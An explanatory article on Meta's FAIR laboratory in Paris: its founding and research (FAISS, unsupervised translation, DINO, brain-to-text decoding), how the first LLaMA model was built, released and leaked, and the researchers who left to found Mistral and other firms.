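# Meta's FAIR laboratory in Paris, the first LLaMA model and Yann LeCun's French career

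## The Paris laboratory: how it was set up and what it published

FAIR Paris is the French laboratory of FAIR, the fundamental AI research group of Meta (called Facebook until 2021). It opened in June 2015 as FAIR's first site outside the United States. Much of the team behind LLaMA, the language model Meta released in February 2023, worked there, and some of its researchers later founded companies in Paris. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, oversaw it from New York.

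Most of the laboratory's work concerned neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means feeding the network examples and changing those numbers slightly each time, so that its output comes closer to the right answer. A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After "the cat sat on the", the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. A large language model is trained this way on very large amounts of text, and its size is usually measured by its parameter count, often in the billions. A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, even when the developer keeps the training data and code private.

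### LeCun and the founding of FAIR

LeCun trained in Paris. He received an engineering diploma from ESIEE in 1983 and a doctorate from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987, according to the Simons Foundation's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. He then went to the University of Toronto, according to Meta's *Yann LeCun*, and in 1988 to AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey.

At Bell Labs, LeCun developed the convolutional network, a design for recognising images. A small grid of weights slides across the image and detects the same pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears. The next layer detects combinations of those patterns, and later layers detect whole digits or objects. Because the network reuses the same grid across the entire image, it needs far fewer parameters than one with separate weights for each pixel. LeCun became a professor at New York University in 2003. Few researchers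 favoured his approach then, and it became dominant in computer vision only after a convolutional network won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

Facebook called LeCun the next year. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that the company at first wanted only advice on deep learning, from him and from Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. When Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked him to join, LeCun said he would not leave his university or New York, and suggested other people. Mark Zuckerberg then became personally involved, and Facebook accepted both conditions. LeCun started in December 2013 and kept a part-time professorship. Many FAIR researchers later held posts at both Facebook and a university, an arrangement Facebook compared in 2018 to that of medical or law professors who also practise.

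### Why Paris

Facebook had earlier planned to open the laboratory in London. The NYU centre's notice of LeCun's appointment listed research teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and AFP (2015), in *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris*, reported that the company had first thought of Britain. Facebook's stated reason for the change, in its announcement of 2 June 2015, was the quality of French researchers, and Schroepfer told AFP much the same. In a Fast Company interview that FOSSASIA (2015) reposted, LeCun ranked Paris and London together as the places in Europe with the most experts, and cited the Xerox research centre in Grenoble as a sign of French strength in machine vision.

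Laurent Solly, the head of Facebook France, said that his side had fought hard within the group for Paris, according to L'Observateur's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which also listed the French tax treatment of research among the attractions. LeCun's role is less clear. Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) credits him with pushing the company to open the laboratory, but it was written ten years later, and the reports of 2015 show him explaining the choice rather than campaigning for it. As director of FAIR, he was almost certainly involved in the decision.

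The laboratory began with six researchers according to AFP, or five according to Genethique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015). The difference may be whether the director, Florent Perronnin, is included. Facebook expected to have about a dozen or more by the end of the year. All of FAIR then had about 45 people. Perronnin had a French telecommunications degree and a Swiss doctorate. According to Technologie (2016), he had spent ten years in industrial research, partly at the Xerox centre that LeCun had praised. Facebook also signed an agreement with Inria, the French public institute for computer science, to open joint work to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Inria already had a similar partnership with Microsoft, and Inria's deputy head for science welcomed the contact with practical problems.

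### Shared students and open publication

The closest tie to French universities was the CIFRE, a national scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student whom a public laboratory co-supervises. According to Meta's *FAIR Paris*, the contract there ran for three years. Facebook paid the salary and provided computers and a supervisor of its own. In return, it got a young researcher's work and time to assess a possible recruit. The state also pays companies a grant for each CIFRE student, though a FAIR speaker told CEO Interviews that this was not the motive. The speaker said there were 20 such students, whose results had been published and used in Facebook's products. Some of the first graduates had gone to universities and others to Google, French companies or start-ups.

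Students received a salary, the right to publish, and more computing power than a university could offer, but had to work on subjects that interested FAIR. The public laboratory supervised them and provided the academic setting for the degree, and in return got joint papers. For example, Jakob Verbeek of Inria's Grenoble centre listed in his slides, *Machine Learning Solutions to Visual Recognition Problems*, a CIFRE project with Facebook for 2016 to 2018 on teaching networks to divide an image into objects. Pauline Luc joined him as a doctoral student in 2016. By 2018 she had published a method for predicting where objects will be in future video frames, with Verbeek, LeCun and FAIR's Camille Couprie as co-authors.

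Public research also lost staff through the arrangement. Matthijs Douze, a permanent engineer at INRIA in Grenoble, took leave to work at Facebook in November 2015, five months after the laboratory opened.

In January 2018 Facebook enlarged the programme. Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive*, reported a doubling of the Paris research staff to 60 and an investment of 10 million euros over five years to raise the number of doctoral places from 10 to 40 and give public institutions servers and data. Facebook later put the starting figure at 15 students and the gift at ten servers. Two million euros a year was little for a company that had made a profit of $509 million in the first quarter of 2015, but a funded student and a server were still useful to a university group. Meyer noted that such spending also gave Facebook something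 to show European regulators.

From the start, Zuckerberg (2015) promised in *Zuckerberg Facebook post and photo about Facebook AI Research Paris* that the team would share its findings with other researchers. FAIR generally published its papers and often the code. This openness meant that Facebook gave up some exclusivity, but it also made the jobs attractive to academics, whose careers depend on publishing, and let outsiders improve tools that the company used itself.

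### FAISS: searching a billion vectors

The work Douze did while on leave led to one of the laboratory's most widely used products. Neural networks can turn a photograph or a sentence into a vector, a list of perhaps a hundred or a thousand numbers, so that similar items get similar vectors. Finding a similar photograph means finding the nearest vector. With a billion photographs, this is slow, and at 128 four-byte numbers per vector, the vectors take up 512 gigabytes, too much to fit in memory.

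FAISS, a software library that Facebook released in 2017, trades a little accuracy for much greater speed. It sorts the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. It also compresses each vector by cutting it into, say, eight pieces and replacing each piece with the number of its closest match in a catalogue of 256 typical pieces. Each number takes one byte, so a 512-byte vector shrinks to eight bytes. For a new query, the program calculates the distance from each piece of the query to every catalogue entry once. It can then find the distance to any stored vector by looking up eight of these results and adding them.

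Jeff Johnson, Douze and Hervé Jégou described the version for graphics processors in *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (2017). Much of their effort went into picking the few smallest distances out of a very long list, which graphics processors do badly. Their search ran 8.5 times as fast as the best earlier one on such hardware. Four graphics processors took less than 12 hours to link each of a billion vectors to its near neighbours, and 35 minutes to do the same for 95 million images.

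The paper lists Douze and Jégou in Paris and Johnson in New York. According to the library's credits, Jégou started it, Douze wrote most of the code for ordinary processors and Johnson wrote the code for graphics processors. So the design came largely from Paris, though the fastest version was largely written elsewhere. Jégou and Douze had published the compression method with Cordelia Schmid in 2011, as Inria researchers, before the laboratory existed.

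### Translation without paired texts

Translation programs normally learn from sentences that people have already translated, but few such texts exist for most pairs of languages. Guillaume Lample and Alexis Conneau, doctoral students whom FAIR Paris shared with universities in Paris and Le Mans, showed that a network can learn to translate from two collections of text, one in each language, with no sentence in common.

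Conneau, Lample and colleagues began by translating single words, in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018). A network gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The resulting clouds of points have roughly the same shape in English and in French, since "cat" relates to "dog" much as "chat" relates to "chien", so the researchers searched for the rotation that lines up one cloud with the other. They trained another network to distinguish rotated English vectors from French ones, and adjusted the rotation until that network failed. They then translated each English word as its nearest French neighbour.

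*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2018) extended this work to sentences. The first version was a crude word-by-word translator. The researchers also dropped or reordered words in sentences and trained the network to repair them, so that it learned what normal sentences look like in each language. In the main step, called back-translation, the program translated a real French sentence into poor English, then learned to recover the French from that English. Because the target was always a sentence that a person had written, each round produced a better translator, which supplied better training material for the next.

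BLEU, the usual measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human one. On English and French the method reached 32.8 for simple picture captions but only 15.1 for a standard test on news. A second paper from the group later that year raised the news result to 28.1, when systems trained on millions of paired sentences scored above 40. English and French are closely related, however, and Marchisio, Duh and Koehn found in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) that results collapsed when the languages were dissimilar or the texts in each language covered different subjects.

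The two students were the lead authors, and their co-author Ludovic Denoyer taught at the Paris university where Lample was enrolled. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, the senior FAIR author, worked in the United States. The work was done mainly in Paris and is a good example of what the CIFRE could produce. Lample later co-authored the LLaMA paper.

### DINO: learning to see without labels

Image recognition long depended on people labelling millions of pictures. Mathilde Caron and colleagues removed that need with DINO, a method introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). DINO cuts several large and small crops from each photograph. A "student" network processes all the crops, and a "teacher" network processes only the large ones. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. If the photograph shows a dog, for example,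 the student may have to produce from a crop of an ear what the teacher produces from a crop of most of the dog. The teacher receives no outside information, since its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

Both networks could satisfy this rule by giving the same answer for every picture. The researchers prevented this by subtracting the teacher's average output, so that no single answer dominated, and sharpening what remained, so that the answers did not all become equally vague. To test the network, they froze it and trained one simple layer on top using the labels of ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand categories. With this layer, the network named the right category 80.1 per cent of the time. Its internal maps also traced the outlines of objects, though nobody had trained it to do so.

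Later versions differed mainly in scale. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* gives 80 million parameters and a million images for the first model, and a billion parameters and 142 million images for DINOv2 of 2023, which scored 86.5 per cent on the same kind of test. DINOv3, the latest, came out in August 2025 with 7 billion parameters and 1.7 billion training images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) also dealt with a problem in long training, where the description of the whole image keeps improving while the descriptions of small patches get worse. They kept the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier stage of the same model. Patch descriptions matter for tasks such as measuring forest cover from satellite pictures. The Decoder's report on the release noted that, on Meta's own benchmarks, DINOv3 improved less on DINOv2 than DINOv2 had on the first version.

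The Paris lab's share of this work is harder to determine than its share of FAISS. Caron was a doctoral student shared between FAIR Paris and Inria in Grenoble, and Jégou and Piotr Bojanowski of FAIR Paris and Julien Mairal of Inria co-wrote all three papers. But the DINOv3 paper lists most of its 26 authors under Meta AI Research, without a city. The core of the project was in France, while the later versions drew on other Meta sites.

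### Brain2Qwerty: reading typed text from brain recordings

The most striking Paris work of 2025 and 2026 is in neuroscience. A team under Jean-Rémi King trains networks to recover language from brain recordings made without surgery. The recordings come from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's faint magnetic fields. MEG gives a cleaner signal but needs a much larger machine.

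In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 healthy volunteers memorise short Spanish sentences and type them without seeing the result. Their system, Brain2Qwerty, took half a second of signal for each keystroke. A convolutional network made a first estimate of the letter, a second network revised it using the whole sentence, and a small language model corrected the spelling. With MEG, the system got 32 per cent of characters wrong on average, 19 per cent for the best participant and 45 per cent for the worst. With EEG, it got 67 per cent wrong. The wrong letters tended to be next to the right ones on the keyboard, so the system was mainly picking up finger movements rather than words in the mind.

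The second version, of June 2026, no longer requires the timing of each keystroke. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in all. One network turns the signal into characters, another groups these into words, and a large language model, Qwen3, writes the sentence. On average 39 per cent of words were wrong, and 22 per cent for the best participant. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the average was 55 per cent without any language model and 43 per cent with the first version's simple spelling corrector, so Qwen3 improved on the corrector by only four points. When the signal is weak, Qwen3 writes fluent but false sentences. One participant's "cars are not allowed on this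 road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs". According to *Text Without Typing*, the first network's character error rate fell from about 50 per cent with 20 hours of recordings to about 25 per cent with 90, and had not levelled off.

The system does not yet decode in real time, although Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) called it capable of doing so. Text appears only after the typing has finished, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). The scanner also fills a room, and all the volunteers could move their fingers, unlike the patients Meta hopes to help. Implants are well ahead, with word errors below 2 per cent for typing. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) got theirs to work for two paralysed people who only attempted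 the movements.

The first Brain2Qwerty paper lists no city for its Meta authors. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, by d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues from the same group, lists King and four others at Meta AI in Paris, and three of those four are also Brain2Qwerty authors. The recordings for the second version of Brain2Qwerty come from San Sebastián in Spain, where Meta has a research partner.

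That other paper, on decoding words that people hear or read, reported a gain of about 50 per cent from processing all the words of a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) have since cast doubt on this result in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*. The three-second stretches of signal for neighbouring words overlap, and the overlap reveals how long each word lasted. When they fed the same network an artificial signal with no brain activity in it, it picked the right word 22.0 per cent of the time, against 22.3 per cent with real recordings. Processing each word by itself removed the clue. The network then scored 9.5 per cent with real recordings and 5.8 per cent with the artificial signal, so the recordings did contain some genuine information about the words.

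## How the first LLaMA was built and released

LLaMA, the best-known product of FAIR Paris, is a set of four language models that Meta released on 24 February 2023. All four were smaller than the largest models of the time. The team wanted models that needed little compute to run, and was willing to use more compute in training to get them.

### A smaller model and more text

The amount of computing needed to train a language model grows with its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it reads. A developer with a fixed amount of computing therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been making their models too large. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than the laboratory's earlier model with 280 billion. By Hoffmann's rule, a model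 should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters.

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that this rule covers only the cost of training. A company trains a model once but pays to run it for every token it processes or generates, and larger models cost more to run. It can therefore make sense to train a small model far beyond the recommended point. The team's smallest model, with about 7 billion parameters, was still improving after training on a trillion tokens.

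As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. A network of 6.7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes over three times as much computation to train as one of 10 billion trained on 200 billion, but a third less to run. If the two were equally good, the computation saved in use would offset the extra training after about 4 trillion tokens. A product with hundreds of millions of users might process that many, but a university group would not. Small models appealed to academics because they fit on a single graphics processor.

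| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 40 | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 60 | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 80 | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 |

The largest model follows Hoffmann's rule almost exactly, so the argument about running costs applies mainly to the smaller models, especially the first two.

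### Data, design and computing time

CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67 per cent of the training text, and C4, a differently cleaned version of the same archive, supplied 15 per cent. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5 per cent each, scientific preprints 2.5 per cent, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 per cent. The team removed duplicate lines and non-English pages from CommonCrawl. It also trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random ones, and threw out pages that did not resemble the cited ones. Training used most of the text once, and Wikipedia and the books about twice.

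All of this text was publicly available, whereas GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM were trained partly on private collections. Public availability did not settle the question of copyright. Touvron and colleagues described the Project Gutenberg books as in the public domain, but Books3, their other book collection, only as publicly available.

LLaMA was mainly an English model, although Meta (2023) said in its announcement that it had chosen text from the 20 languages with the most speakers. The paper mentions 20 languages only for the Wikipedia data, and they include Danish and Slovenian, which are not among the most spoken.

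The network is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Touvron and colleagues changed some details, all of which earlier models had already tried:

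- They rescaled the numbers going into each step instead of those coming out, which makes training more stable. GPT-3 did something similar.
- In the small network, they replaced a function that turns negative numbers into zero with SwiGLU, which Google had used in PaLM. With SwiGLU, one set of numbers controls how much of another set gets through.
- The original transformer adds each token's position once, at the start. LLaMA instead rotates vectors in every layer by an angle that depends on position, so that attention can respond to the distance between two tokens.

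The team also made the training code faster. For example, the code skips comparisons between a token and later ones, since a token may draw only on earlier tokens. The team trained the largest model on 2,048 Nvidia A100 graphics processors, each of which handled about 380 tokens a second. At that speed, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 21 days.

Those three weeks cover only the successful training run of a single model. The team estimated that the whole project occupied the 2,048 processors for about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, including 777 megawatt-hours for the final runs of all four models.

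### Results

LLaMA-13B did better on most tests than GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020. It scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both models had scores, though sometimes only narrowly. The widest gap was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where LLaMA-13B scored 78.1 per cent and GPT-3 scored 60.5. But GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and OpenAI had newer models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9 per cent and GPT-3 43.9, while one of the newer OpenAI models scored 77.4.

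LLaMA-65B performed about as well as Chinchilla and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. It beat PaLM on five of seven common-sense tests and Chinchilla on all five that both models had taken. The paper's text lists BoolQ as an exception, but its table shows LLaMA ahead of Chinchilla there too. Touvron and colleagues took rival models' scores from those models' own papers, so small differences may come from how each team ran the tests.

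LLaMA-65B's main weakness was on MMLU, where it scored 63.4 per cent against Chinchilla's 67.5 and PaLM's 69.3. The team suspected that its training data contained too few books. The data included 177 gigabytes of books and scientific papers, while the rival models were trained on up to two terabytes of books. LLaMA-65B also solved only 10.6 per cent of MATH, a set of school mathematics problems. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics, solved 33.6 per cent.

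The team also tested the models for harmful output. The models continued 100,000 pieces of text, and an automatic service scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.106 for the smallest model and 0.128 for the largest. When the team added an instruction to be polite and respectful, the smallest model's score fell to 0.081, but the largest model's rose to 0.141. On a test of stereotypes, LLaMA-65B was slightly less biased than GPT-3 on average but more biased about religion.

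LLaMA-65B truthfully answered 57 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues still considered this low and warned that the model was likely to make up answers. They also wrote that their tests were not enough to understand the risks fully.

### Was it made in Paris?

Four months after the release, Meta (2023) wrote that its researchers in Paris had "formed the team that built and deployed LLaMA". According to Blockchain News, LeCun gave a similar account on X in November 2025, crediting about a dozen people at FAIR Paris.

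The paper lists all 14 authors under "Meta AI" and names no city. One of them, Lample, had been a doctoral student at the Paris laboratory. Eleven had left Meta by May 2025, according to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, and six of those were at Mistral or Kyutai, both in Paris. Their later jobs are only indirect evidence of where they worked while at Meta, but they fit what Meta and LeCun wrote.

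LLaMA's core team was in Paris, but people elsewhere in Meta also contributed. Naman Goyal, one of LLaMA's authors, had been a lead author of OPT-175B, a language model that another FAIR team released in 2022. Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, who had led OPT, helped remove duplicate text from LLaMA's training data, and Meta's infrastructure group supported the computing.

McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* summarises a report by The Information on how the LLaMA and OPT teams competed for processors. The OPT team was mostly in the United States. The Paris researchers thought that a smaller model could compete with larger ones, but felt they were getting too little computing power to build it. The dispute reached senior managers. Antoine Bordes, who headed the Paris laboratory, resigned a week before the release, worn out by keeping Californian hours. Meta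 later dropped OPT and had members of both teams work on Llama 2. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others over computing.

The Paris team eventually got a great deal of computing power, whatever it had lacked earlier. It estimated that the final training run of LLaMA-65B took about 1.02 million processor-hours, compared with 0.81 million for OPT-175B. LLaMA-65B had far fewer parameters but was trained on much more text.

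LeCun had stopped leading FAIR in 2018 and did no work on any Llama model, as he explained in the same post on X. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a Financial Times interview that Ars Technica republished, Heikkilä presents Llama as part of Meta's scramble to answer ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, and does not mention the Paris team's role. This account fits the later versions better than the first. The first LLaMA took five months of computing and was released in February 2023, so work on it had started by about September 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, but ChatGPT probably changed Meta's willingness to release the model.

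### The release and the leak

According to The New York Times (2023), the model, then called Genesis, was almost ready in January 2023. When the Paris researchers asked for permission to release it openly, Meta's legal and policy staff objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could attract regulators. Meta had also recently been embarrassed by Galactica, a language model for science that it withdrew after three days. But LeCun had long argued that outside developers would improve an open model and help Meta catch up. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly, and in late January he decided to go ahead.

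Meta released the first LLaMA fairly cautiously. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have the weights. It gave the model to 4,000 researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reports. Meta could not recall the copied files the way it could shut down an online chatbot, so from then on the licence restrained only people who chose to respect it.

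Outsiders built on the model within weeks. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which stored each weight in about four bits so the smaller models could run on a laptop. Stanford researchers trained LLaMA to follow instructions, using examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The result, Alpaca, behaved comparably to the OpenAI model at modest cost. It was much more useful than the first LLaMA, which mostly just continued whatever text it received.

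Critics thought the release was reckless. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing, and called opening such models "a terrible idea". Stanford researchers showed that LLaMA could easily produce racist text. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's approach was risky, and compared it unfavourably with OpenAI's.

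Meta defended the release by arguing that few researchers could study large models, and that wider access would help them reduce bias and false statements. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, agreed with Meta and pointed out that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done more good than harm so far. Those models were a weak precedent because they were much less capable than LLaMA-65B. The article argued more persuasively that, after the leak, dishonest users would have the model anyway, while honest ones would obey the licence. Alpaca's makers, for example, held back their weights while they talked to Meta. The benefits to research appeared almost at once, whereas Ladish's warning was a forecast. Neither side had measured how much the model added to the spam or fraud that people could already produce by other means.

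### From Llama 2 to Muse

In July 2023 Meta dropped the research-only restriction and offered the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, Fortune (2023) reported. According to LeCun in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders had argued every week about whether to release it. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed for release, and Zuckerberg finally agreed. LeCun told Heikkilä that Llama 2 was a "watershed" for the industry. Companies could now build products on a capable model without paying for access or breaking a licence.

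By then the work had moved from FAIR to a new product organisation called GenAI, which made Llama 2, 3 and 4, but the teams overlapped. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists six of the original 14 authors among the project's leaders and core contributors, with Hugo Touvron and Goyal in the scientific leadership.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, damaged Meta's reputation. Many independent testers could not reproduce the test results Meta published. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle News' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. As he was leaving Meta, LeCun told Heikkilä that the results were "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He had not worked on Llama 4 and was on poor terms with Meta's new AI leadership, but his explanation accounts for the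 testers' difficulty, because no single model had achieved all the published scores.

LeCun also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined GenAI. Meta put its effort into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The labs' models are called Muse.

For part of 2026 Meta seemed to be giving up on open weights. But in August it released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics processor. When the much stronger Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, though, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

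Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) partly answered the question for the larger models on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion for any one token. This is another way to reduce running costs, though all the parameters still have to fit in memory. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. It still trailed the best Chinese ones, which had come out months earlier.

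## Who left, and the companies they founded

By May 2025, just over two years after LLaMA's release, 11 of its 14 authors had left Meta, and only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar remained (Johnivan, *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, 2025). Those who left had spent an average of more than five years at the company, according to McKay's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*.

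Five of them were at Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had co-founded it, and Baptiste Rozière, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril had joined them. Of the other six, Edouard Grave was at the Paris laboratory Kyutai, Armand Joulin at Google DeepMind, Gautier Izacard at Microsoft, Eric Hambro at Anthropic, Aurélien Rodriguez at Cohere and Naman Goyal at Thinking Machines Lab.

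Before Llama 2 came out in July 2023, the Wall Street Journal found that six of LLaMA's 14 authors had left or were about to, according to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. OPT, the competing model built mostly in the United States, had also lost eight of its 19 authors. The shares are almost the same, so conditions in Paris cannot be the whole explanation. Meta was moving processors from research to a new product group at the time, which affected both teams.

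### Mistral

Lample, Lacroix and Arthur Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023, two months after LLaMA's release. Mensch came from Google's DeepMind (Fortune, 2025), where he had worked on Chinchilla. Lample and Lacroix had been interns, doctoral students and then researchers at Meta, according to Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors. Between them, the three founders had helped build Chinchilla and LLaMA, the two models whose results supported the use of small networks.

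Contrary Research traces Mistral to 2021, when the three founders, who disliked the industry's turn towards proprietary models, began to discuss how to bring AI development back to open source. This motive explains leaving DeepMind better than leaving Meta, since FAIR published most of its work. But LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and the Paris team had struggled to get processors. In their own company, the founders could choose the licence and spend everything on models. Investors were also eager, and by 13 June 2023 Mistral had raised more than 105 million euros, according to *Building With Mistral* (2023) by Lightspeed, its main backer.

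The first model, Mistral 7B, appeared in September 2023 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had about as many parameters as the smallest LLaMA and the same 32 layers. The main change was that each token attends to only the previous 4,096 tokens, rather than to all the preceding text as in LLaMA, which takes more computation when the text is long. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, through the tokens in between. Over 32 layers the reach is in theory about 131,000 tokens, although the network may not retrieve distant details reliably.

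Mixtral, released that December, used another method to reduce computation. Each layer has eight small networks, called experts, where LLaMA has one, and a selector sends each token to two of them. The model has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token, so running it takes roughly as much computation as running LLaMA-13B.

The founders also brought practical experience that was not in any paper. Lample has described a choice of numerical precision that looked safe in small tests but made the error rise about two weeks into a large Llama run. A team that had never trained a model of that size would have had to discover such problems for itself.

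a16z, an American investment firm with a stake in Mistral, wrote that most developers who adapt open models were planning their work around Mistral's. An investor has reason to exaggerate, but large companies did sign up. By September 2026 Mistral operated in 20 countries and had more than 125 large customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, according to Techzine. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is also a major shareholder. It led the previous funding round with 1.3 billion euros.

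In the summer of 2024 Mistral was valued at almost 6 billion euros. In September 2026 it raised another 3 billion at a valuation of more than 21 billion, including the new money. According to Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm, no European technology company had ever completed a larger equity round. Mensch had said in 2023 that he wanted to create "a European champion", but much of the money comes from outside Europe. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026), Samsung of South Korea led the 2026 round, and the American firms BlackRock and a16z and the French state bank Bpifrance also took part.

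Mistral still releases open weights, now for large models as well as small ones. In late October 2026, according to The Next Web, it published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory.

### A study of 123 careers

In April 2025 the Paris consultancy Asterès tried to trace everyone who had worked at FAIR Paris. For its report, *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), it looked up 123 people by hand, mostly on LinkedIn, and checked the list with current FAIR staff. It then sorted the 123 by how they had joined and where they were working at the time of the study.

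Sixty-four of the 123 had joined as doctoral students, most or all of them under the CIFRE scheme of shared supervision, and 42 of them had finished their theses. Twenty-six of those 42 worked outside Meta. Of the 59 who had joined as researchers or engineers, only nine had left. Asterès expected a gap because doctoral contracts, unlike research posts, end after three years.

About half of those who left were at AI start-ups and about a quarter at large American technology companies. Nine were at Mistral, six at Google DeepMind's Paris office, three at Kyutai and three in French public research. Others had gone to Apple, Microsoft, the defence company Helsing and the carmaker Stellantis. Few of the people whom public laboratories had helped to train had returned to public research.

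Meta paid for the study, though Asterès states that it worked independently. Meta could use the results to show that its laboratory benefited France. Asterès did not claim that the laboratory caused its former members' success. The study had no comparison group, and students good enough for FAIR might have founded companies anyway.

Asterès was also careless with the numbers in *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025). The text gives 35 leavers, as does a heading in the French edition, but the same heading in the English edition gives 31. Asterès reported the destinations of 32 people, but its percentages are correct only for a total of 31. The figure of 31 may leave out people who had moved abroad, but the destinations include a Silicon Valley start-up. The charts put the total at 122 in the French edition and 124 in the English one.

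According to the study's summary, 93 per cent of those who left the laboratory stayed in Paris. In the body of the study, 93 per cent of the whole group, including those still at Meta, work in France, and the figure for leavers is 90 per cent. The mistake changes little, since most leavers stayed in the country.

The low departure rate for researchers is harder to reconcile with Business Insider's count of departed LLaMA authors, which dates from almost the same time. Part of the difference comes from Asterès's categories. Lample and Lacroix joined as doctoral students, so they are not among the nine researchers who left. Rozière and Izacard also began as students, and Goyal and Hambro worked at Meta's sites abroad, which leaves five departed LLaMA authors. Antoine Bordes, the laboratory's former head, and a co-founder of the medical software company Nabla bring the number to seven. If Asterès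 is right, only two other researchers left in ten years.

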